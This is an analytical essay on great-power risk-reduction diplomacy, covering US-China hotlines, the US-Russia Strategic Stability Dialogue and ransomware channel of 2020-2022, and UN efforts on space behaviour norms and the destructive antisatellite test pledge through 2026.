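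China accepts some transparency. It agreed in 2009 to exchange missile launch notices with Russia. According to the 2015 White House fact sheet, Washington gave priority to a similar arrangement with China, but the Chinese account of the same military talks does not mention launches. Yet in September 2024, two months after suspending the arms control talks, China notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. Beijing seems more willing to give such notice case by case than to promise it every time.

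### Calls that nobody answered

The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, and in 2015 they completed an annex on crisis communications that set out how to use it. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused. Its defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call because it had shot down what Beijing called a civilian airship.

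A similar failure occurred in 2001. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, killing the Chinese pilot, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. Kurt Campbell, Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used its hotlines with China, they had rung for hours in an empty room.

The Chinese military has answered American calls at other times. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, spoke to his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and again in January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol. Intelligence had suggested that Beijing feared an American strike, and Milley assured Li that none was coming. China could expect reassurance from those calls, but a complaint about its balloon in 2023. The cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they resemble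 the American experience with Russia, where the nuclear link worked better for explaining an alert than for accusing Moscow of hacking.

Part of the trouble may be that Chinese officers cannot say much in the first hours of a crisis, before the party leadership has settled its position. Chinese officials also object in principle, arguing that crisis lines and "guardrails" make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China and so might encourage them to do it. In June 2023 the defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace.

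This has some logic, because fear of an accident could make Washington more cautious, but there is little evidence that it did. The Pentagon said in 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of its aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade, yet US flights continued. Austin told the same conference that dialogue was "not a reward" but a necessity. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication that November, and senior commanders were speaking again within weeks.

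Frank Rose, a former assistant secretary of state, suggested at the 2020 discussion that the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center be linked to a similar Chinese office. Regular launch notices would give staff on the link routine work between crises, as treaty notifications long did on the Russian link. Staff in Beijing would then be on duty at any hour to receive a message, though the leadership could still tell them not to reply.

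## Cyber and space in the US–Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue, 2020–2022

Unlike Washington and Beijing, Washington and Moscow held regular nuclear talks to which they could add other subjects. Between 2020 and 2022 they brought space into those talks and opened a separate channel on cyber security. The cyber channel led to the arrest of a ransomware gang in Russia. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended both the talks and the channel before they had produced a formal agreement on space or cyber security.

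### From a cancelled round to a space group

The United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and the two governments resumed them in Helsinki in September 2017. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, recounts in *Russian-U.S. Strategic Stability Talks* (2020) that Russia cancelled a round planned for March 2018 after alleged Russian cyber attacks led Washington to decide against holding consultations on cyber security. Moscow behaved as if the nuclear talks depended on the cyber ones, though neither government had formally linked them. The Russian analyst Shakirov writes in *Mutual Warning* that Russian interference in the 2016 election had made cyber talks politically toxic for Donald Trump's administration.

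Space was an easier subject than cyber. In January 2020 Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, met the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, in Vienna, and they agreed to start a dialogue on space security. The pandemic delayed it. Trump then put a special envoy, Marshall Billingslea, in charge of nuclear arms control. Billingslea wanted China in the talks, and when he met Ryabkov in Vienna on 22 June, the Americans set up Chinese flags in the room.

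The two men agreed on three working groups but may not have agreed on their purpose. An American official told The Wall Street Journal that the groups would cover nuclear warheads and doctrine, verification, and space systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *No Progress Toward Extending New START*, Russian officials told the newspaper Kommersant that Moscow had not necessarily agreed to discuss warheads.

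### Vienna, July 2020

The groups met in Vienna from 27 to 30 July. The first day's session was on space and reportedly lasted 13 hours. That session was the first formal US–Russian meeting on space security since 2013. The American delegation included a Space Force commander, and Russia sent officials from its foreign and defence ministries and its space agency.

The two governments described the meeting differently. In the US Department of State's *Briefing With Assistant Secretary for International Security and Nonproliferation* (2020), Ford called it the Space Security Exchange and traced it to his own security dialogue with Ryabkov. He described that dialogue and Billingslea's arms control talks as "two parallel tracks". The Russian Foreign Ministry listed space as one of several expert groups in a single "bilateral strategic dialogue", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian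 Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. The Americans separated the talks partly because of how jobs were divided in Washington, but each government's description also suited its interests. A single dialogue allowed Moscow to ask for something on space in return for nuclear concessions, as it had in Geneva in 1985.

Ford suggested a direct link between the two countries' satellite operators so they could ask each other about a close approach before it led to an accusation. He also wanted governments to affirm that the law of armed conflict applies in space, and took the UN cyber groups as his model. That overstated their success, since the 2017 group had broken up partly over disagreement about that law.

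Four days before the meeting, US Space Command accused Russia of testing a weapon in orbit on 15 July, when the satellite Cosmos 2543 released an object near another Russian satellite. Moscow said it had been inspecting its own spacecraft. The meeting went ahead. An operators' link might have been useful in this kind of dispute, but the State Department reported afterwards only that the two sides had "exchanged views" on threats, policies and doctrine and discussed a future agenda.

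### Two offers in the autumn of 2020

On 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before the US presidential election, Vladimir Putin publicly offered Washington a four-part programme on cyber security. *Putin proposes new information security collaboration to US* (Paganini, 2020) quotes the terms. The two governments would restore a regular high-level dialogue and keep using the links they had set up in 2013. They would exchange guarantees not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, including elections. They would sign an agreement on preventing incidents in the "information space", modelled on the Soviet–American naval agreement of 1972. According to TASS's *Putin*, he separately asked all countries to promise not to strike first with information and communications technologies (ICTs).

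Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, captains keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks and signal their intentions. This works partly because a captain can see the other ship and its flag. A network operator who finds an intruder often cannot tell who is behind it, and spies will not announce their operations. Still, the idea of a cyber equivalent was more than propaganda. *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that American diplomats had proposed something similar by 2017. Governments could at least notify each other of cyber exercises.

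The guarantee on elections was harder to take seriously. VOA's *Putin Offers U.S. a ‘Reset’ on Cybersecurity* rated Putin's statement misleading and accused him of meddling in the U.S. election at the time he made it. A mutual guarantee would also have implied that both countries were meddling in each other's elections. The Trump administration did not take up the offer.

On 5 October in Helsinki, the Americans made their own offer to prolong New START if both countries froze their total number of warheads and accepted intrusive checks at the factories that make them. Russia refused, and Ryabkov said that the two sides had to address strategic stability "in a complex", including space, missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Russia then agreed to a one-year extension and a political commitment to a freeze without insisting on this wider agenda, but the two sides still disagreed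 over verification. In February 2021 Joe Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years and added nothing to it.

Some American officials shared Moscow's broad view of strategic stability. Ford (2020) defined it as a situation where no great power has a significant incentive to use force directly against another, a definition that covers space and cyber operations. But he thought nobody could adequately define or verify a ban on weapons in either field. He preferred norms of behaviour, with coalitions of states penalising those who broke them.

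### "Capabilities and actions with strategic effects"

Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and announced an "integrated" Strategic Stability Dialogue, which was not a negotiation but was meant to prepare for future arms control and risk reduction. Biden said the world would learn within six months to a year whether this was "a strategic dialogue that matters", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks*.

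Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman and Ryabkov led the first round in Geneva on 28 July, and the delegations agreed to settle on topics for expert groups before the next round. At the second round, on 30 September, they created two groups and announced them in a joint statement (US Department of State, 2021). One would discuss "Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control" and the other "Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects".

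The second title names no weapon, probably because any list would have started an argument over whether to include American missile defence. Ryabkov wanted a new "security equation" that covered offensive and defensive arms, conventional weapons able to hit strategic targets, space and cyber security. The Russian scholar Romashkina (2022), in *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability*, names missile defence and short-range nuclear weapons among the subjects on which compromise looked hardest. Under the agreed title, each government could raise its concerns without conceding that its own systems were open to limits.

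The group's title covered conduct as well as hardware. "Capabilities" could mean an interceptor or an antisatellite missile, while "actions" could mean jamming a warning satellite or breaking into a command network, by any means. The Congressional Research Service (2021) thought the wider agenda might include military practices and statements of doctrine that could complicate a crisis. The phrase "strategic effects" limited the group's remit by consequence, so it would normally include the hacking of a launch network but not of a bank. That limit kept the remit fairly close to the narrow, nuclear meaning of strategic stability.

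This avoided the dispute over definitions that had stalled the UN debate on space weapons, but only because the group's task was to hold discussions. Anyone drafting a limit would still have had to decide which interceptors had strategic effects. According to *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups* (Bugos, 2021), the groups were to meet before a third full session, which still had no date in November.

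### Why cyber security went to another channel

At the June summit the presidents also agreed to expert talks on cyber security and assigned them to Russia's Security Council and the US National Security Council instead of the diplomats. The main reason was ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. In May an attack had shut down the Colonial Pipeline and caused fuel shortages on the US East Coast. Criminals hit the meat company JBS two weeks before the summit and the software firm Kaseya two weeks after it. Washington did not accuse the Russian government of the pipeline attack but wanted it to stop gangs on its territory. Arms control negotiators could do little about the gangs, so the White House needed to reach people who could order arrests. It also wanted results sooner than nuclear talks were likely to produce them.

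| | Strategic Stability Dialogue | Cyber channel |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | Wendy Sherman, deputy secretary of state | Anne Neuberger, deputy national security adviser |
| Russian lead | Sergey Ryabkov, deputy foreign minister | Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of the Security Council |
| Known meetings | 28 July and 30 September 2021, 10 January 2022 | Four online by mid-July 2021, at least one more later, plus calls and e-mails |
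| Washington's priority | Nuclear weapons, including types New START did not limit | Ransomware |
| Moscow's priority | Everything with strategic effects, especially missile defence | A wider agenda, including military command systems |
| Main result | Two working groups | Arrests and an exchange of infrastructure lists |

Moscow never fully accepted the separation of cyber talks from the Dialogue. In an interview republished by NAMIB, a Russian information security association, the Russian Foreign Ministry later called the cyber group one of the "bricks" of the dialogue on strategic stability. Ryabkov said in July 2021 that the two sides should connect cyber security more directly with strategic stability, however important ransomware was to the Americans. He wanted to discuss attacks on military command and control. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, the Dialogue itself regularly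 covered cyber risks to crisis stability.

Ryabkov had a point, because an attack on nuclear command systems is the cyber danger that most clearly belongs in talks on preventing nuclear war. Washington also had some reason for suspicion, since Russia had already agreed in the 2015 UN norms to help other states against cyber criminals and now seemed to want a broad agenda in return. Russia's Foreign Ministry thought it too early for binding agreements on the subject, which suggests that Moscow wanted a discussion more than a quick deal.

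American agencies had to decide how much to tell Russian investigators about suspects, and the investigators complained that they were told too little. Khramov thought the Americans mainly wanted to be able to say at home that "we made the Russians do it".

### The REvil arrests and the end of the channel

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had broken up REvil, the gang behind the JBS and Kaseya attacks, at the United States' request. The White House welcomed the operation and said that one of the 14 men arrested was also responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack, according to Shakirov.

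The arrests were the most concrete result of either set of talks, but they do not look like ordinary police work. Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and on the day the arrests were announced, hackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites. Moscow may have wanted to show Washington what it would lose if relations broke down over Ukraine. Arresting so many suspects at once also suggested that Russia could have acted earlier. The case continued after the invasion, and a Russian court imprisoned four of the men in October 2024. By the summer of 2022, however, security researchers had noticed REvil attacking again on a smaller scale.

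Khramov, who had led the Russian side, gave the most detailed account of how the channel ended. He said in April 2022 that the two governments had exchanged lists of critical infrastructure and that Russia, after the arrests, had proposed joint measures to protect it. According to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*, the White House then told Moscow that it was withdrawing from the talks and closing the channel. The Foreign Ministry dates this to March.

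American officials have said much less about it in public. The obvious explanation is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which TASS's report does not mention. Washington was helping Ukraine defend its networks and could hardly have kept working with Russia's Security Council on plans to protect American power grids.

### An antisatellite test between sessions

On 15 November 2021, less than seven weeks after agreeing to discuss "actions with strategic effects", Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a ground-launched missile, and the debris endangered the International Space Station. Neither side had agreed in the Dialogue to suspend or announce such tests, so the test did not violate any commitment made there. The Russian military had presumably been preparing it for a long time.

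The Dialogue had not prevented the test, but the United States continued the talks while condemning it. In a video call on 7 December, Biden and Putin said they were ready to continue working together against cyber crime.

The Soviet Union held off testing during the antisatellite talks of 1978–79, but those talks were about an actual limit. In 2021 the two sides had agreed only on the name of a discussion group, so Russia had little to gain by delaying its test. It may even have preferred to show that its missile worked before anyone proposed a ban, as some Pentagon officials had wanted to do with theirs in 1979.

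In December Russia published draft treaties that would have stopped NATO from admitting new members, and the Dialogue's last meeting, an extraordinary session in Geneva on 10 January 2022, dealt mainly with those demands. The United States offered to discuss missiles and military exercises in Europe but would not give Moscow a veto over NATO membership. Washington suspended the Dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the third full session planned in September never took place.

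### The unofficial proposals of 2023

American and Russian experts outside government had meanwhile been discussing the problem Ryabkov raised. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) brought them together in Moscow in 2019 and online in 2020 and 2021. Its co-founder Sam Nunn and his group of Americans had proposed nuclear risk reduction centres in 1983. NTI published six proposals in September 2023 but warned that the participants did not necessarily agree with all of them.

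The first is that neither country should interfere with the other's nuclear weapons, or with the command, communications and warning systems behind them, in peacetime or in a crisis. This would rule out spying as well as sabotage. NTI argues that neither side would lose much, since anything spies learned from these systems would probably not be decisive, though intelligence agencies might well disagree.

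The two governments would also have to clarify which systems they meant, including those shared with conventional forces. A list that helped careful hackers avoid these systems would also help attackers find them. NTI concedes that verifying such a promise with much confidence may be impossible, and that third parties could still break in.

Several other proposals require less trust. Each country could search its own nuclear systems for weaknesses and isolate them better from conventional ones. Congress had already ordered such a review in the United States. Each country could also require whoever can order a nuclear strike, who in the United States is the president, to approve any cyber operation able to disrupt another country's nuclear forces. An overconfident military unit could then not start a nuclear crisis on its own authority. NTI also wants the two governments to use their cyber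 hotline within hours of a suspicious incident, and to pool public data on missile launches in a virtual version of the joint centre that they never opened in Moscow.

The last proposal is to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely affect nuclear command or warning systems. As Ford notes, the 2018 US nuclear policy review said that significant non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on those systems, might justify a nuclear response. The nuclear policy Russia published in 2020 has a similar clause. With this exception, both countries would give up their less credible threats, such as nuclear retaliation for an attack on a power grid, but keep the one most likely to matter in a false alarm.

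### After New START

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, provided the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the balance of deterrence. In the statement, printed in PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons*, he also ordered Russian agencies to watch American preparations to put missile-defence interceptors in orbit. American activity in space was therefore a possible reason for Russia to abandon the limits.

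Trump said in October that it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to prolong its limits. That day he called for experts to work on a new and better treaty but did not say whether it should cover space, cyber operations or AI. American and Russian officials also agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore high-level military contacts.

Moscow has set separate terms for cooperating on cyber crime. Khramov said in December 2025 that cooperation could resume under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal matters if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). Such cooperation is closer to what the Americans asked for in 2021 than to the talks on military command systems that Ryabkov wanted.

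## Behaviour norms in space and the ban on destructive antisatellite tests, 2020–2026

In August 2020, a month after American and Russian officials discussed space security in Vienna, Britain suggested at the UN that governments say which acts in space they found threatening and work towards rules against them, rather than keep trying to define a space weapon. The clearest rule of this kind so far is a promise not to destroy a satellite in a missile test. The United States made that promise in April 2022, and 36 other states had joined it by October 2023. Russia, China and India, the other countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, had not.

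### Watching what satellites do

Aidan Liddle, Britain's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament (CD), presented the idea in Geneva on 26 August. In *A new initiative on outer space security*, Liddle (2020) argued that space talks had long been deadlocked because it is difficult to verify what an object in orbit can do and because the talks had become entangled with missile defence. In a panel discussion that December, recorded in Space Court Foundation's *Reducing Space Threats*, he argued that existing tracking equipment at least shows how an object behaves.

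Suppose a Chinese satellite with a robotic arm moves to within a few kilometres of a Japanese one. Under the Russian–Chinese draft treaty on space weapons (PPWT), the satellite's legality would depend on why its builders gave it the arm, which Japan cannot find out. A behaviour norm might instead require China to give notice and keep a minimum distance. Japan would know whether China had given notice and could measure the distance from the ground.

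The General Assembly adopted the British resolution on 7 December 2020 by 164 votes to 12, with six abstentions (Liddle, *Space resolution adopted*, 2020). The resolution, *Reducing space threats through norms, rules and principles of responsible behaviours* (2020), encourages member states to "characterize actions and activities that could be considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening". It covers ground stations and radio signals as well as satellites. It contained no norms itself, and Liddle told the December panel that there was "nothing to comply with" yet. Unlike the European Union with its code of conduct, Britain asked for views before drafting any rules and left open whether the result should be a treaty.

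Russia tried to stop the resolution with a motion that the First Committee was not competent to consider it. It argued that the subject was the peaceful use of space, which belongs to the Fourth Committee, and lost the vote heavily. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, told the same panel that other opponents found terms such as "responsible behaviour" subjective, or wanted only a treaty. A Chinese critique, *On the New Initiative for Responsible Space Behaviors*, also questions the division of acts into responsible and irresponsible. It recommends starting from existing law and agreeing on where that law falls short.

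The charge of subjectivity has some merit, because trackers can measure a manoeuvre but not its purpose. The Assembly admitted in its resolution that interpreting the behaviour of space objects is difficult. In March 2025, for example, US officials said that China was practising "dogfighting" in orbit after five satellites manoeuvred near one another. In *Space security governance*, a chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Raju (2026) objects that all five satellites were Chinese and that the manoeuvres were not evidence of preparation for combat.

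Destroying a satellite is much less ambiguous. By May 2021, 29 states and the EU had sent the UN their views, and limits on missiles that create debris were a common theme, according to the British Foreign Office (FCDO) paper *Responsible behaviours in outer space* (2021).

### The test of November 2021

On 15 November 2021 a Russian missile hit Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite about 480 kilometres up. The collision produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track (Aerospace Corporation's *U.S. To Abstain From ASAT Tests In Call For Space Norms*, 2022). The seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russians, sheltered in their docked spacecraft.

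Other countries could work out what had happened without Russia's help. Satellites that watch for nuclear attack can detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radar operators who had been tracking one object in a known orbit now found a cloud of fragments.

A collision pushes each fragment in a slightly different direction. Fragments that gain speed climb higher on the far side of the Earth and those that lose speed dip lower, but at first they all pass near the point of impact on every orbit. Analysts can trace the paths back to the place and time of the collision, then compare these with the missile's launch. Some pieces of Cosmos 1408 climbed above 1,000 kilometres, and many sank past the International Space Station's altitude of about 420 kilometres. Most have since burned up in the atmosphere, unlike much of the wreckage from China's higher-altitude test in 2007. Russia confirmed the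 test of Cosmos 1408's destruction the next day but denied that it had endangered the station.

Russia had earlier fired the same system, Nudol, several times at empty points in space, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. Those flights left no debris in orbit, and outsiders would find them harder to distinguish from missile-defence tests. A ban on destroying satellites is therefore much easier to verify than a ban on all antisatellite (ASAT) missile tests.

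Two weeks before the Russian test, the First Committee voted to create an open-ended working group (OEWG) on responsible behaviour in space. Russia opposed the group but said it would support discussion there, according to the European Space Policy Institute's *Executive Brief No. 54*.

### The American pledge, word by word

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American pledge at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 18 April 2022. In the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), the United States "commits not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The pledge covers only testing, and only tests that are destructive and use direct-ascent missiles.

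| Wording | What stays outside the pledge |
|---|---|
| "commits" | Any treaty obligation; a later president can withdraw the promise |
| "not to conduct" | Developing, buying, storing and deploying the missiles |
| "destructive" | Firing at an empty point in space or deliberately missing a satellite |
| "direct-ascent" | Weapons that enter orbit before they attack |
| "missile" | Lasers, jammers and cyber operations |
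| "testing" | Shooting down an enemy satellite in a war |

The pledge allows non-destructive tests, and weapons engineers can learn a lot about a missile's guidance without hitting anything. The United States can also keep practising against ballistic missiles with interceptors like the one that destroyed a satellite in 2008. Washington described that operation as a safety measure, not a test, so under that description the pledge would not have prohibited it.

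Leaving out weapons that first enter orbit is harder to justify if the aim is to prevent debris. The Soviet interceptor of the 1970s exploded beside its target, which could also leave a lot of debris.

But the narrow wording makes the pledge workable. It covers any interceptor that destroys a satellite in a test, so nobody has to decide whether a missile-defence interceptor is an ASAT weapon. The pledge also let the Pentagon keep its existing weapons, which must have made it easier to accept. The White House openly said that fewer such tests would serve American security and commercial interests. It criticised the Russian test of 2021 and the Chinese test of 2007, but did not mention the American interception of 2008 or India's test of 2019.

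### The vote at the UN

On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, which called on all states to make the same commitment. The official roll call, the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), records 155 votes in favour, nine against and nine abstentions, with 20 members not voting. Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria voted against. India and Pakistan abstained, though press accounts have misstated India's vote. The Central African Republic had supported the text in committee, and Foust found no explanation for the change.

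Russia and China objected that the resolution left states free to develop and keep ASAT missiles, which was also the main American complaint about the PPWT.

The UN General Assembly called the commitment an "urgent, initial measure" and acknowledged that other kinds of ASAT weapons might do similar harm. It also suggested further moratoriums, which could contribute to a treaty later.

States could vote for the resolution without making the pledge themselves. Just before the vote, France became the ninth country to follow the United States in making it, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). Secure World Foundation counted 37 pledging states, including the United States, after Costa Rica and Norway joined in October 2023, and the total may be somewhat higher now. The 37 included every EU member but no African state.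 More than a hundred governments had voted for the resolution but not made the pledge, perhaps because most had no missile that could reach a satellite.

### A promise that cost little

Critics can fairly say that the states making the pledge gave up almost nothing. Of the 37, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and it already knew that its interceptors could do so. Russia, China and India have not made the pledge and remain free to test.

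No state is known to have carried out a destructive direct-ascent test since November 2021, but this is weak evidence that the pledge works. From 2007 to 2021, states destroyed four satellites with missiles. If such events happened at random at that rate, the chance of nearly five years without one would still be roughly one in four. Eleven years also passed without one between the American interception and the Indian test, before any state had made a pledge.

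Restraint by China and Russia may have more to do with the risk from debris than with a resolution they opposed. China has kept a crewed space station in low orbit since 2021 and is launching large numbers of satellites, and debris from a new test might endanger all of them. Russia's cosmonauts were among the people who had to shelter from debris in 2021.

A promise that requires little of the states making it can still be useful if it adds to the embarrassment of states that act otherwise. Critics of Russia's 2021 test had to rely on general duties, such as the Outer Space Treaty's requirement of "due regard" for other states' interests. The next country to destroy a satellite in a test will visibly be doing what 155 governments have asked all states not to do. Russia might accept that embarrassment, as it did in 2021, but it would probably matter more to India, which abstained on the resolution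 and wants good relations with most of the states that supported it.

### Working groups and a veto, 2022–2024

The space OEWG began meeting in May 2022 under Hellmut Lagos of Chile. Its members discussed existing law first, then threats, and then possible norms, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*. The group ended in 2023 without an agreed report, largely because Russia objected. The General Assembly had created the group over Russia's opposition, but the group worked by consensus, so Russia could block a report.

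In December 2023 the Assembly approved two more working groups, one to continue discussing norms and another, which Russia favoured, to work towards a binding treaty.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on space was already discussing what such a treaty might contain. It adopted a report by consensus in 2024, which WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints. The previous space GGE had failed in 2019 because the United States thought the draft report looked too much like a treaty. The subjects listed in Project Ploughshares' *A Short Guide to the OEWG on PAROS in All Its Aspects* suggest that the second attempt went better because experts could agree on which questions a treaty would have to address without agreeing to a treaty. These subjects include how to define key terms, which prohibitions to explore and whether verification is feasible.

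In February 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing an orbital nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Moscow denied. The United States and Japan then drafted a Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. According to UN Geneva's *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of space arms race resolution* (2024), the resolution had more than 60 co-sponsors. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for it in April and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

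Russia argued that the Council should oppose all weapons in space, including conventional ones. A Russian draft to that effect failed in May, with seven votes for and seven against. This was the familiar dispute about placing weapons in space, but the veto still looks odd because Russia was refusing to reaffirm a rule that had bound it since 1967. Russia may have wanted to keep up the pressure for a wider ban, as its diplomacy since 2008 suggests. The veto also did nothing to ease American suspicions.

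A behaviour norm is of little help against such a weapon, because a satellite carrying a nuclear warhead could orbit like any other until someone set off the warhead. According to Secure World Foundation's *July 2026 Newsletter* (2026), experts who met in May 2026 to discuss verifying the ban favoured combining better tracking, data from companies and new techniques for detecting warheads on satellites, rather than renegotiating the treaty.

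### American interceptors in orbit

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile-defence system, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. An interceptor in low orbit is within range to hit a missile from any one launch site for only a few minutes on each pass, so a working system would need a great many of them. Trump promised $175 billion for Golden Dome. Raju cites independent cost estimates from $161 billion to $542 billion and notes that many experts doubt space-based interceptors would work reliably. She writes that if the United States does deploy them, it will be the first country to openly place weapons in orbit.

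The interceptors would make the PPWT's central promise, not to place weapons in orbit, much more relevant. They also weaken a long-standing American objection to the treaty, that nobody can verify what a satellite is for, because Washington has announced what the interceptors are for. Other countries would know that the United States had put weapons in space, though they might still have trouble counting them.

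The Golden Dome plan fits within the American test pledge. An interceptor already in orbit is not a direct-ascent missile, so destroying a satellite with one in a test would not break the wording of the pledge. Tests against ballistic missiles are also outside it. Russia and China can therefore argue that the United States gave up a kind of test it no longer needed and kept the freedom to deploy the weapons it wanted. This was hardly the intention, since a different administration made the pledge in 2022, three years before Golden Dome, but the result is the same for a Chinese or Russian official deciding whether to support the pledge now.

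American allies, who led the work on responsible behaviour, have found the subject awkward. An interceptor is a capability, but placing one in orbit is an act, which they could in principle call threatening. Raju found that no ally took a public position on Golden Dome in 2025 apart from Canada, whose defence minister said it should join. Until recently Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council not actively pursuing counterspace capabilities, meaning ways to attack or disrupt satellites, but its June 2025 defence review suggests investing in them, both on the ground and in orbit. This is compatible with a behaviour norm, which does not restrict what a state owns, but it makes Britain a less disinterested sponsor.

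Moscow has also again linked missile defence to nuclear cuts. A Russian official said in January 2025 that the American plan "puts an end to the prospects of strategic offensive arms reduction". Russia and China jointly condemned the plan in May. Raju is not convinced that the plan will change their arsenals, since both countries were already modernising their nuclear forces, but she expects it to make arms control talks harder.

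At the UN that autumn, the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space (PAROS), and Ukraine abstained. American diplomats objected to the resolution's reference to the PPWT, which they called "a failure". The United States had given similar reasons for voting against the resolution in 2018, so its objections predate Golden Dome.

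### One working group with two tracks

In late 2024 Brazil and Egypt led an effort to merge the two planned working groups. The resulting space OEWG has a mandate to meet for two weeks a year from 2025 to 2028 and recommend measures on PAROS "in all its aspects" (UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*). A single group is easier for small delegations to follow, and neither side can run its own process while ignoring the other side.

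The group could not agree on an agenda in February 2025 because its members were divided over how to balance voluntary and binding measures. It spent the April session on procedure as well, and held part of it behind closed doors. Raju's *Open in Name Only*, citing West (2025), reports that experts blamed repeated Russian objections.

Delegations settled the agenda in July by creating two tracks, one for possible legal obligations and the other for voluntary norms. Samson and West (2025), in *Space Security in Geneva*, point out that many subjects appear on both, including the use of force and the deliberate destruction of satellites. They see a risk of duplication but also a chance for delegations to connect the two tracks. For instance, a norm against destroying satellites could later become a treaty rule with little change in substance.

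The combined group has also argued over what it may discuss. Members of the earlier group had spent much time on what "due regard" in the Outer Space Treaty requires. In July 2025 Russia said that interpreting the phrase amounted to revising international law and was outside the group's mandate. China wanted to discuss what was legal or illegal rather than what was responsible. Britain, Austria and the Netherlands replied that interpretation is a normal part of applying law. Under Russia's position, the group could do little to improve on the existing treaty except write a new one.

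Delegations to the space talks disagreed about humanitarian law, as the UN cyber experts had in 2017. Russia suggested that the Outer Space Treaty's article on international law applied only in peacetime and so would not extend the law of war to space. Italy answered that humanitarian law does not authorise the use of force. Russia and Iran also argued that commercial satellites supporting military operations could be legitimate targets. Few delegations disputed this, but several insisted that an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians who used the same satellites.

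No delegation mentioned Golden Dome by name in July 2025, and the American delegation spoke only once, to reply to another state. Members restricted outside organisations to a single statement on the last day. Few of these organisations attended, and only the International Committee of the Red Cross spoke.

The third session, held in Geneva from 6 to 10 July 2026, brought more specific proposals. A Canadian working paper explored turning the test moratorium into a treaty. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes an event at which the Canadian legal officer Curtis Schmeichel compared this idea with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. He said that in both cases states had seen the harm tests did, and others could observe a violation. The 1963 treaty was only a partial ban because its negotiators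 could not agree on how to verify a complete one.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a helpful comparison, but the main nuclear testers at the time, the United States and the Soviet Union, both signed it. A treaty against destructive antisatellite (ASAT) tests without Russia, China or India would bind only one of the four countries that have carried them out, and only if the United States joined. France and China refused to sign in 1963 and later tested in the atmosphere, China from 1964 to 1980 and France from 1966 to 1974. Both eventually stopped, so a rule can outlast early refusals, but they could move their tests underground. Countries that want to demonstrate an ASAT missile have a roughly similar option, because they can fire it at an empty point in space.

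Pakistan, which had abstained on the test resolution in 2022, presented draft recommendations that contained both treaty obligations and voluntary norms. The recommendations covered the use of force, intentional damage to satellites and uncoordinated close approaches. Other proposals were more modest. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggests that states use the existing UN register of space objects to mark satellites that civilians and aid agencies depend on. The Philippines, in whose waters debris from Chinese rockets has repeatedly fallen, called for reliable and timely notice of launches (PhilSA, 2026).

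The merger has brought the two sides closer on some subjects. Canada, one of the states that prefer voluntary norms, is exploring a treaty, and Pakistan is willing to combine norms and treaty obligations in one document. The two sides are at least as far apart as before on weapons in orbit, because the United States now plans to build weapons that Russia and China want to ban.

In theory, Russia and China could accept a test ban in exchange for limits on American interceptors. That would be a poor bargain for the United States, which has already given up these tests without asking for anything in return and would have to give up part of Golden Dome to get the other two to follow. The group next meets in November 2026 and is due to make its recommendations by mid-2028.

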